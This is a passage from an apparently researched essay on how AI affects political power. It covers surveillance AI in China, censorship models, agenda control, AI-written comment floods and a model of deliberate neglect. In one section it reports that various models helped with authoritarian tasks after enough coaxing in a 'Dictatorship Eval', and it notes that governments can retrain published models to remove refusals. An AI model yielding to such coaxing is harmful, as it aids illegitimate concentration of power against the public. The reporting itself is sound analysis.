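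They also found that in the year after a police department bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. An MIT economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) expects that autocracies may come to look less violent as surveillance depends less on costly police forces, because they can deter unrest before it starts. But the departments were still hiring. They needed fewer people on the street and more who could interpret the software's output, so the government still depended on its police.

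The study can't show that AI keeps the Communist Party in power, and Beraja and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They measured reported unrest, not the party's chances of losing power. Although the weather is random, police chose how much AI to buy, and those who bought more may also have done other things that the researchers couldn't see. Controlling for police hiring and past unrest made little difference, however. The data also predate generative AI. Facial recognition software helps police find a protester, but officers still have to make the arrest and judges still have to pass sentence.

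Beraja and colleagues also found that repression helped the AI industry. A firm that won its first public security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also more likely to start exporting. Unrest therefore led to purchases that produced more AI, some of which other governments could buy.

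Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. Their institutions tend to get worse around the same time. In a Taipei Times (2024) commentary, the researchers advise against concluding that the software causes this decline. They think that a regime seeking more control both buys the software and weakens institutions. They also found suggestive evidence that countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies later.

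Later work on China is mostly consistent with the original result. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs and matched them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres and only in the most heavily watched places, and they may have pushed some protests a few streets away. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that the police use the software to find organisers before a protest grows.

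Protest in China has nevertheless kept increasing, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. Unpaid wages and seized land still make people angry, despite the cameras. This is consistent with the work of Beraja and colleagues, who estimated how much unrest AI prevents, not whether total unrest rises or falls. But it shows that plenty of dissent remains under one of the most advanced surveillance systems in the world. Carrozza and colleagues also stress that the system still relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police. They are more worried about governments that never had such a network and can now buy a partial substitute. If they are right, AI may be more useful to a half-democratic government that is tightening control than to one that already has firm control.

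### Poor data and false alarms

Rulers also need people to tell them the truth, and AI may not remove that need. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued that AI could make dictators' decisions worse. Officials whose careers depend on good figures will report them even when they are false, and a system trained on those figures will reproduce the errors. Feedback loops like the one in predictive policing would also be harder to correct in a country where few people dare to point them out.

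Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested a related idea with a model that a Chinese social media company uses to judge how politically sensitive a post is. Yang applied it to ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter (Farrell, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, 2023). After decades of censorship, people avoid saying dangerous things online, so the data used to train a censorship model contains few examples of what it is supposed to catch. Yang found that models became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. The loss was greatest in a crisis, when people start to say what they think, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Adding more of the same data hardly improved accuracy.

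Adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, outside the censors' reach, did help. Yang and Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, have since concluded in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable for repressive AI. Their work is only a partial objection to the cooperation argument, because a regime that silences its own people can make up for some of the lost data by collecting what freer people write.

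The problem also affects some uses of AI more than others. People can watch what they say more easily than they can hide their faces, which may be why facial recognition seems to work in China while censorship models struggle. Masks do help, though, and Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that most women she saw there the previous year were wearing sun masks that hid nearly their whole face, probably out of vanity. Poor data about public opinion would also matter less to a ruler who no longer needed the public.

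AI might make it easier for dictators to get advice that is both loyal and competent. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose, so he values loyalty in subordinates above competence and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser could in principle offer both, but it would still rely on reports from frightened officials, so it might only give the dictator better arguments for the same mistakes.

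Surveillance software also makes errors, and these are a serious problem when opponents are rare. Suppose a city of one million people contains 1,000 organisers of protests. Software that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would flag 900 organisers and 9,990 other people. The police could use a stricter setting that flags half of the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else. That would flag only 999 other people, but it would miss 500 organisers. The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off a calibration dilemma, according to the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*. They expect regimes to swing between the two settings, cracking down until people get angry and then easing off until the opposition recovers. Their example is China's zero-COVID policy, whose broad monitoring flagged huge numbers of people as risks and contributed to widespread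 unrest.

A ruler may be able to tolerate this dilemma. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone, and that most people won't object as long as the mistakes fall on a small minority. The lockdowns were different because they disrupted daily life for a large part of the population. Better software would also reduce the problem. If it could flag 90% of the organisers and only 0.1% of the rest, the police would catch 900 organisers and wrongly flag 999 other people. Roberts said in the interview that more accurate surveillance may provoke less backlash and so become stronger.

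### AI in the hands of challengers

A ruler's opponents also need people's cooperation. A group that wants to expose a corrupt official has traditionally needed volunteers to read documents, a lawyer to advise on them and a room to meet in, and the police could infiltrate or close down any of these. Roberts suggested to Truex that AI could do some of this work. One person might use it to search a million pages of government records for evidence to use in court against a local authority, without recruiting anyone who might be an informer.

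Citizens don't necessarily need their government's permission to use such tools. Many Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and retrain it to remove political restrictions. Pan considers this one of the more hopeful facts about AI in China, but warns that there would be less reason for hope if companies stopped publishing their models and people had to rely on a few services that obey the censors.

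But when it comes to force, challengers gain less from AI than rulers do. A protest works largely because many people turn up, and software can't replace them. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* describes how young Kenyans organised the protests of 2024 and 2025 through hashtags, livestreams and mobile money. It also describes how surveillance systems in African countries tend to appear near protest routes and opposition activity. Phones made it easier for Kenyans to gather a crowd, but protesters still had to stand in the street, where cameras could record them.

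The language models that citizens consult may also favour the government. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports, from six studies, that government control of the media already affects what the models say, because they learn from what those media publish. This bias may matter little to a dissident with a specific question, but it matters for someone who is only beginning to wonder whether the official story is true.

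AI should therefore help challengers most where exposing a problem has consequences for those responsible. In the invented ministry, a claimant could use AI to collect a few hundred refusal letters, find the question on the form that the refusals have in common, and send the result to a journalist. That would be enough to threaten the contract in a country with a free press and working courts, but without them it might only lead the police to the claimant.

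### How much of a check subordinates were

Amodei's version of the argument assumes that people often refuse cruel orders, but in many historical cases they carried them out. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. The party replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army went in without him. Pan similarly describes officials who tolerate mass internment. If subordinates nearly always obey, a ruler gains little by replacing them with machines.

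Counting refusals understates how much rulers are restrained by needing their troops' cooperation, however, because rulers who expect disobedience will often avoid giving the order. East German security forces had prepared to stop a march in Leipzig in October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, but they let it pass when about 70,000 people turned up. No officer there had to be as brave as Xu, because commanders could see that a crackdown might fail or start a bloodbath. Machines that obeyed orders would have removed part of that doubt.

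Subordinates also slow things down without refusing orders, because they misunderstand instructions, favor their friends and work limited hours. Roberts told Truex that government surveillance used to be limited by how many people a government could recruit, train and supervise, and that AI may reduce governments' reliance on people with interests of their own. This seems a stronger basis for the cooperation argument than conscience, because a clerk with no moral objection to reading other people's letters may still get through only a hundred a day.

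Subordinates therefore did little to restrain a determined ruler with a united army, but much more to restrain one who was unsure of support. By this reasoning, AI would add least to the power of regimes that are already secure, and more to that of an unpopular incumbent who can't be certain the police will show up. This fits the finding that weak democracies buy surveillance AI after unrest.

### Whether AI could refuse

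Some AI developers want their models to take over part of the soldier's role as a check on power. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. A California Law Review article, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, quotes the constitution's passage on power, which compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage instructs Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

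If this worked, it could be a stronger check than human conscience. Xu's refusal failed because another general was available, but a refusal by one model would apply to every copy of it at once. That also makes the check fragile. The 20 officials in the example each had a separate chance to object, whereas 20 copies of one model, given the same facts, would tend to object together or not at all. The minister would then face something closer to a single official with a 5% chance of refusing.

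Models also may not refuse when they should. Truex mentions Andy Hall's "Dictatorship Eval", a test in which various models helped with authoritarian tasks after enough coaxing. The rules can change as well. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will need to amend the document and thinks it is much too early to make that difficult. This is sensible because the text surely contains mistakes, but it means that the ban on helping Anthropic seize power depends for now on Anthropic's willingness to keep it.

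A government that dislikes one model's refusals can also use another. It could retrain a published model to remove the refusals, just as a Chinese dissident can retrain one to remove political restrictions. Governments that rent AI from abroad have less freedom. Pan pointed out that autocracies that use Chinese or American models for surveillance could lose access if Beijing or the company concerned cut them off. Their rulers would need fewer police officers but would depend on a foreign supplier, who may be harder to intimidate. China and the United States wouldn't have this problem because they have their own AI industries.

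Rules against illegitimate power are least useful when an incumbent stays within the law and moves slowly. Officials in the invented ministry asked the software only to sort some letters, draft options for a contract and summarise the week on one page. A model that refused any of these tasks would be useless for office work, and a model that processes one letter at a time can't detect the combined effect of them all. Human officials often can't see the whole either, but they can talk to each other about what they've seen.

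Which cases the rule covers depends on how a model interprets "illegitimate". If it means unlawful, the rule doesn't cover the president whose plan the courts approved. Nor does it cover another case in Forethought's report, in which engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a new system, management replies that these would hurt productivity, and the system ends up following any legal instruction. A broader test, such as whether an action would help someone escape elections, courts or the press, would cover more cases. But a model using that test would sometimes refuse an elected government's lawful orders because of a political judgement that a private company had trained into it. Many voters would object to that, including some who dislike the government.

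Forethought's recommendations include a narrower rule, that government AI should not serve partisan interests. This would cover, for example, a request to delay complaints from opposition districts until after an election, which might be hard to call a seizure of power. The rule would not have helped the claimants, because the ministry's software favoured no party. In cases like theirs, requiring the AI to report problems may be more useful than allowing it to refuse instructions. The mail software could keep sorting every letter as instructed and also send a count of repeated complaints to an auditor whom the minister can't dismiss.

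## How AI could shape which problems get attention and which decisions are delayed

Counting repeated complaints helps claimants only if somebody then raises the faulty form for discussion. Political scientists call influence over that step agenda control, which covers which problems people discuss in public and which ones come up for decision. An incumbent with enough agenda control can keep most problems from being debated, so it rarely needs to win an argument.

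Work on which problems get political attention builds on *The Semisovereign People* (1960), by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, which compares politics to a fight that bystanders can join. The losing side has a reason to involve more people, while the winning side would rather keep the fight private. The rules and habits of institutions also let in some conflicts and keep out others.

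"Two Faces of Power" (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, criticised how other political scientists measured power. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at who got their way in important city decisions, and had found no single group in charge. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses every dispute that never reaches a decision. They described an academic who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The minutes would show no conflict and nobody using power. Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective power stops people from having a grievance at all, by shaping what they know and want.

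Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago regulated it in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the difference to US Steel, which dominated Gary and hardly needed to lobby because local politicians expected it to object. Scholars still dispute how anyone can prove why something didn't happen.

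A researcher using Dahl's method would find nothing wrong in the invented ministry, because no dispute ever reached the minister. Bachrach and Baratz would have looked for disputes in the mail queue. Lukes would have asked about the claimants who never wrote, perhaps because a chatbot's answer made losing the payment sound normal.

### Where AI can act on the agenda

| Where AI comes in | What it could change | Who controls it |
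|---|---|---|
| Ranking feeds | Which topics people see first, and how often | The platform, through the goal it sets for the ranking |
| Summarising news | Which stories and details people hear about | The AI company or the publisher |
| Answering citizens' questions | Which causes and remedies come to mind | The AI company and, indirectly, whoever wrote the text the model learned from |
| Sorting complaints | Which letters count as the same problem | The office that chooses the categories, and its vendor |
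| Briefing officials | Which problems reach a minister, and in what order | The officials who set the template, and the vendor |
| Flooding consultations | How much opposition there seems to be, and how long it takes to read | Anyone who can pay for it, within the agency's rules |

People did most of these jobs before AI, but each clerk sorts letters slightly differently, whereas one piece of software can make the same omission in every office that uses it.

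Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, describe government as a loop. Citizens send in demands, institutions process them, and the public reacts to the results. The draft lists seven ways in which AI could damage this loop:

1. Belief homogenisation: many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate draws on a narrower range of ideas.
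2. Belief reinforcement: an assistant that remembers its users and agrees with them makes their existing views harder to change.
3. Congested bureaucracy: cheap AI-written submissions arrive faster than officials can deal with them.
4. Epistemic flood: producing a plausible claim costs far less than checking it.
5. Unauditable authority: AI systems make so many decisions, with such unreliable explanations, that nobody can properly review them.
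6. Normative centralisation: a government that buys an AI model also imports its developer's values.
7. Power concentration: AI replaces people's work, so institutions depend less on citizens.

The first two failures can occur together, because people can describe an issue in the same terms while growing more certain of opposite conclusions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think all seven are already visible to some degree, though their evidence is much better for some than for others. They also point out that several of these failures don't require a badly behaved model. For example, a million objections written by models could bring an agency to a halt, even if each one is honest and polite.

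### Changing the subject

The best evidence on how a government uses online posts to steer attention comes from emails that an anonymous blogger leaked in 2014 from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a Chinese district of about 470,000 people. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 social media posts from these emails. Chinese internet users call the writers of such posts the 50 Cent Party, after a rumour that they are paid 50 cents per post. Nearly all the leaked posts came from government offices, and the researchers found no sign that anyone received extra pay for writing them.

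In a random sample of 200 posts, none argued with the government's critics, although journalists and academics had assumed that these people did so. King and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the full set was cheerleading for China, its revolutionary heroes and similar subjects, and another 14% was bland praise or suggestions. Posters might have reported only their most cheerful work to the office, so the team also collected 167,977 posts directly from 498 of the accounts. Cheerleading made up 51% of these, and argument only 6%.

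The posts also came in bursts. About 1,100 appeared right after riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, many of them about local economic development or Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Another 3,500, on various topics, followed a railway explosion in Urumqi. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was strategic distraction, drawing attention to one matter so that another gets less. They estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

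The study shows what officials posted and gives good reasons to infer why they posted it. It doesn't show that the posts worked, since the researchers didn't measure whether people talked less about the riots. Some bursts also have a simpler explanation, because officials will post about martyrs on a public holiday for martyrs in any case.

But propaganda that changes the subject seems harder to spot than propaganda that argues. The team found that 65% of 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50 Cent Party argued about politics or taunted foreign countries. Users were looking for government propaganda in arguments, which contained hardly any of it.

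People wrote all of the leaked posts, as far as the researchers could tell. If each post took 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a million tokens cost $1, a language model could write a year's worth for about $22,400. Writing may never have been the main constraint, though, because a government also needs accounts that look real and platforms that leave them up. Cheap text should matter most to incumbents without hundreds of employees to spare, such as a mayor or a mid-sized company. An incumbent could also draw attention away from one real problem by letting another get worse, whereas cheerful posts at least leave the underlying problem as it was.

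### What people think and what they think about

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen observed that newspapers often fail to change readers' opinions but strongly influence which subjects readers have opinions about. Researchers call the second effect agenda-setting, and an experiment suggests that it can be large. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White (2017) persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them randomly choose when a few outlets at a time would publish stories on the same policy area. Over the following week, the stories added Twitter discussion of that policy area equal in total to about 63% of a normal day's volume.

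Most experiments on feed ranking have measured opinions. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. After ten days, users' feelings towards that party had shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

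Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found evidence closer to agenda control on X. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological feed or to X's algorithm for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalty didn't change. Switching the algorithm off didn't produce a comparable shift back, apparently because users kept following the activists they had found through it. This may also help explain why the Facebook study found so little, since its users had spent years with the algorithm before researchers switched it off.

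A platform can also show people more or less political content overall. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a large randomised experiment on Twitter, by Huszár and colleagues (2022), in which personalised ranking amplified political content, and amplified one side of politics more than the other. These findings suggest that ranking can change people's priorities without changing their party loyalty, so a study that measures only loyalty could miss the effect. They don't show a platform burying a particular scandal.

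### When people ask an assistant

Chatbots can change opinions. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal data about its opponent, the odds that the opponent came to agree with it more were 81% higher than against a human. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues (2025) had likely Trump voters talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris, which moved them about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation added little. The most persuasive models worked by filling their answers with factual claims, which also tended to be less accurate. Because this study was much larger, personal data probably matters less than Salvi's result suggests.

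In all these trials, however, the researchers chose the topic. A company that wanted people to forget a chemical spill would gain little from a chatbot that argued about it, even persuasively. Researchers could better test agenda control by giving people different AI news summaries for a few months and then asking them to name the country's most important problems.

Citizens normally choose what to ask an assistant, so it sets the agenda less than a feed does. But its answers still include some causes and remedies and leave out others, and that selection depends partly on its training data. Waight and colleagues showed that state media affect models' answers. They first examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, and found that about 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with text that the Chinese state had scripted or circulated. There were 41 times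 as many of these documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention certain leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

The team then gave Llama 2, an older model with public weights, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 documents, its answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters read both answers in one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to Beijing 75% of the time, but were evenly split on questions unrelated to China. In a comparison of 37 countries,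 the less free a country's press was, the more asking questions in its own language produced answers that favoured its government, though this is only a correlation.

The commercial models in these tests were already old when the study came out in 2026. Messing, one of its authors, has since found that newer models complete passages of state media from memory substantially more often. This suggests that they were trained on the material, but does not by itself suggest that the material slants their answers. The problem may be worst in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, finds that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

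Developers can filter some of this out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian-language text on certain topics. They did so partly because Russian law now punishes people for expressing one side of the argument, which makes the remaining online text lopsided. The paper also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network about a third of the time. Filtering seems justified here, but the developer decides which topics need it, which is also a form of agenda control.

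Waight and colleagues measured how favourable each answer was, but not what it left out. Omissions may be the larger effect of censorship, since a model can't learn about a strike that nobody was able to report.

### Small effects and many sources

Sceptics have good evidence that the media change few minds. Studies of election campaigns since the 1940s have found that coverage mostly strengthens what people already believe, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that fears about online "filter bubbles" were overblown. People also get their news from several places, including their friends, so they will probably hear about a big story even if a feed buries it.

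This is convincing about mass opinion in a free country, but agenda control often depends on only a few people. The faulty benefits form needed one editor, committee chair or minister to take an interest. Software that briefs those people could keep the form off the agenda without changing what anyone else thinks, and an experiment on thousands of ordinary users would not detect it.

Having many sources also helps only if they miss different things. Suppose someone follows five news outlets, each with a 50% chance of missing a particular story. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If all five outlets choose their stories with the same model, or the reader replaces them with a single assistant, the chance of missing the story could be close to 50%.

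If a few assistants were the main source of news, a government that wanted a subject played down would need to pressure only a few companies. Editors can read a rival's front page and point out what is missing, but an assistant's answers are private, so people can't see what it left out of anyone else's. Competition might help, since researchers want models that come up with unusual ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think this competitive pressure is weak in settings such as government communications, where people prefer a safe and consistent answer.

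However, assistants are easier to test than editors. Waight and colleagues put thousands of prompts to several models in dozens of languages, and no newsroom would have let researchers question its editors that extensively. A reader can also ask an assistant what its summary omitted, but people rarely ask about a problem they've never heard of.

### Why delay favours the existing arrangement

An incumbent who can't keep an issue off the agenda may still be able to delay a decision on it for years. The old rule stays in force while officials deliberate, so delay helps anyone who benefits from that rule. Delay also attracts less anger than refusal, because nobody has formally said no.

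Overload is the simplest way to delay decisions. Suppose an office can deal with 100 objections a week, and 90 arrive each week at random intervals. In the simplest queueing model, an objection spends an average of 1/(100 − 90) of a week in the office, or half a working day. If 99 arrive, the average is 1/(100 − 99), a full week. So 10% more objections make the average time ten times as long. Once more than 100 arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing until somebody changes the rules.

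People can overwhelm a government office with requests even without AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent Maricopa County, Arizona, so many records requests that it had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI makes this easier. The vice mayor of Vacaville, California, said that AI-generated requests were slowing the city's replies to other residents (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare official attention to a congested road. Each group does better by submitting more requests, but everyone then waits longer.

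A demand for more analysis can take even longer to deal with. American agencies generally have to answer every significant point that the public raises about a proposed rule, or a court may strike the rule down. Staff can answer a thousand identical letters together, but fifty different technical objections, each with its own studies, could take them months. Language models have made such objections much easier to write. The process was already slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a recent change to a single number in the US standard for fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

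Delay protects whatever arrangement already exists. Powerful groups benefit more often because existing arrangements tend to suit them, but delay can also help people with less power. A British service called Objector.ai finds grounds for objecting to planning applications and drafts the objections, and some of its users are presumably residents opposing a large developer. Similarly, a government that wants to abolish an environmental rule may have to consult on it first, which delays the change.

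### The Southern California air rules

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, considered rules to phase down gas furnaces and water heaters. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most proposals attract fewer than ten comments. The board voted 7 to 5 to reject the rules.

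The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that the emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink, the consultant who organised the campaign, is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. Klink didn't answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

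Many people took this as a case of AI defeating a clean-air rule. Government Technology reprinted an early version of the story under the headline "AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision." CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, then told the Los Angeles Times that AI had not written the letters, though the company offers that service and clients were using it in other campaigns. He wouldn't explain how the company had produced them. The campaign says it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, and real supporters might well have sent them.

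It's also unclear how many of the emails were fake. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unwitting senders could be from about 15% to 95%. There were other suspicious signs, including an email that thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule the agency had written. In the Bay Area, ten people disowned letters from a similar campaign that used another company's platform.

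Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said that they had made a "massive difference", but a consultant has an incentive to say so. One changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, so the emails decided the outcome only if they moved at least two members. Those members had other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many residents were worried about the cost. A coalition that included the gas utility had weakened and delayed the rules before the vote, according to Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades*.

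The case is therefore decent evidence about what happens when an agency is flooded with comments, though it is poor evidence about AI. An agency that normally gets a handful of comments had no good way to tell whether 20,000 emails came from 20,000 worried people, and AI can only make that harder. The case also shows how a defeat can turn into a delay. After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7–4 to consider weaker options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. A committee took over the discussion, and when Takemura wrote about it the following year, the agency had set no date for returning to the rules. If the agency's estimate of lives saved covers 2027 to 2053, as its figure for health costs does, the average is about 90 lives a year.

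### Protecting consultations without closing them

Agencies can use AI to read comments too. US federal agencies already report more than 3,600 uses of AI, and Caputo argues that it could help agencies get through masses of comments and help courts and the public check the results. This would remove much of the advantage of flooding an agency with comments. But whoever sets up the software then decides which comments count as significant, and an agency that strongly wants a rule may be quick to dismiss objections as spam.

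Other defences make taking part harder. An agency might require a complicated form or charge for a faster reply. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that such barriers mostly keep out people with little time or money, while a trade association can hire someone to fill in the form. They prefer consultations that don't reward volume. A lobbyist can't flood a panel whose members the government draws by lot, for example. In 2024 Taiwan picked 447 citizens at random to discuss fake celebrity advertisements online, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Parliament then passed a law, and such advertisements fell by 94% within a year, though the drop may be mostly due to the law rather than the panel.

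A new California law, SB 1159, will restrict automated participation from January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). It stops AI systems from requesting public records in their own right and bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. People may still use AI to help them write, as long as they send no more than an ordinary person would. CiviClick supports the law, which would probably not have stopped 20,000 people from each agreeing to send one email. It might stop a benefits claimant from using AI to request the records of several hundred refused claims, because ordinary people don't send that many requests.

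## Letting one problem worsen to draw attention from another

After the riots in Shanshan, Chinese officials changed the subject with cheerful posts. An incumbent could also change the subject by letting another problem grow until people talk about that instead. This is one form of deliberate neglect, which means leaving a problem unsolved because the incumbent benefits when it persists or grows.

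Suppose the minister in the invented benefits ministry finds out about the faulty form after all. Correcting it would mean admitting that several thousand people lost money under a contract the minister signed. Callers to the ministry's phone line also wait for over an hour, and most people blame the previous government, which cut the staff. The minister has the money to hire more operators but doesn't spend it, reasoning that if newspapers are covering the phone queues, they will have less room for the form.

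This is deliberate neglect if the minister could have shortened the queues, knew it, and would have done it if the queues hadn't been useful as a distraction. The last condition is the hardest to check, because an outsider who sees only the queues could explain them in several other ways. An incompetent minister might have tried to hire operators and failed. A minister with honest priorities might have spent the money on flood victims, and would have done so even if the form had been perfect. A minister who closed a working call centre would have created a crisis rather than neglected one, and creating a crisis takes an action, which usually leaves more evidence.

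Incumbents can also exploit a crisis they had no part in. On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser to Britain's transport secretary, emailed colleagues that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury" and suggested news about councillors' expenses. Nobody in the transport department could have prevented the attacks, so this was opportunism rather than neglect.

### A model with two problems

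A small model helps to show when the minister's plan would work. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers describe no real government.

Let s₁ be the severity of the faulty form and s₂ the severity of the phone queues. The public divides its attention between them in proportion to severity. Let b₁ and b₂ be the blame the minister would suffer if the form or the queues got all the attention. People also turn against whoever is in charge when life gets worse generally, and c measures how strongly they do so. The minister's total loss is:

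(b₁s₁ + b₂s₂) / (s₁ + s₂) + c(s₁ + s₂)

Suppose both problems start with a severity of 4, b₁ is 10, b₂ is 2 and c is 0.125.

| What the minister does | Severity of form | Severity of queues | Loss from blame | Loss from discontent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Lets the queues grow | 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ends the queues | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Corrects the form | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

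Letting the queues grow helps the minister a little, and ending them would be a disaster for the minister because the form would then get all the attention. But correcting the form is by far the best choice, so letting the queues grow makes sense only if there is an obstacle to correcting it, such as a contractor with powerful friends. With these numbers, correcting the form would have to harm the minister by more than 3.5 in some other way before longer queues became the better option.

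A severity of 12 is also the most the minister would want. Above 12, the extra discontent outweighs the extra benefit of distraction, and if the queues reached a severity of 28, the minister would have gained nothing.

Now suppose people are quicker to anger, so that c is 0.5. The loss starts at 10. If the queues grow to 12, the loss also rises to 12, so the minister no longer gains by letting them grow. But ending the queues would raise the loss to 12 too. The minister would do best to leave them as they are, and would want to end them only if c reached 2. Voters who are angry enough to stop a minister from making a problem worse may therefore be far from angry enough to get it solved. If the model is roughly right, we should expect incumbents to leave useful problems alone much more often than they let them grow.

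The result depends heavily on the assumption that attention is limited. If blame for the two problems added up, longer queues could only hurt the minister. Some evidence suggests that problems compete for attention. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the US government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. Crenson, whose study compared air pollution in Gary and East Chicago, also interviewed political leaders in 51 American cities. Lukes recounts that where people were concerned about business and industrial development, they tended to ignore dirty air.

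But Crenson also found that similar issues tend to promote each other. A campaign for one benefit that everybody shares, such as clean air, can help a campaign for another. This suggests that the minister has chosen a poor distraction, because a journalist who interviews people about waiting on the benefits line will soon meet somebody who was calling about a lost payment. A row over something unrelated, such as immigration, would hide the form better, though a benefits minister may have no control over that.

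The model also assumes that the public never finds out. If people learned that the minister had let the queues grow on purpose, they might blame the minister as much for the queues as for the form, which would raise b₂ to 10 and the loss to 12. A one-in-six chance of exposure would then be enough to cancel the expected gain.

### Keeping an enemy alive

In most related models from economics and political science, the neglected problem helps the incumbent for a reason other than distraction. Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues, in *The Need for Enemies* (2016), consider a politician whom voters choose for a particular skill, such as fighting guerrillas. Once the politician has finished the job, voters have less reason to keep him or her in office. Winston Churchill, for example, lost an election two months after leading Britain to victory over Germany in 1945.

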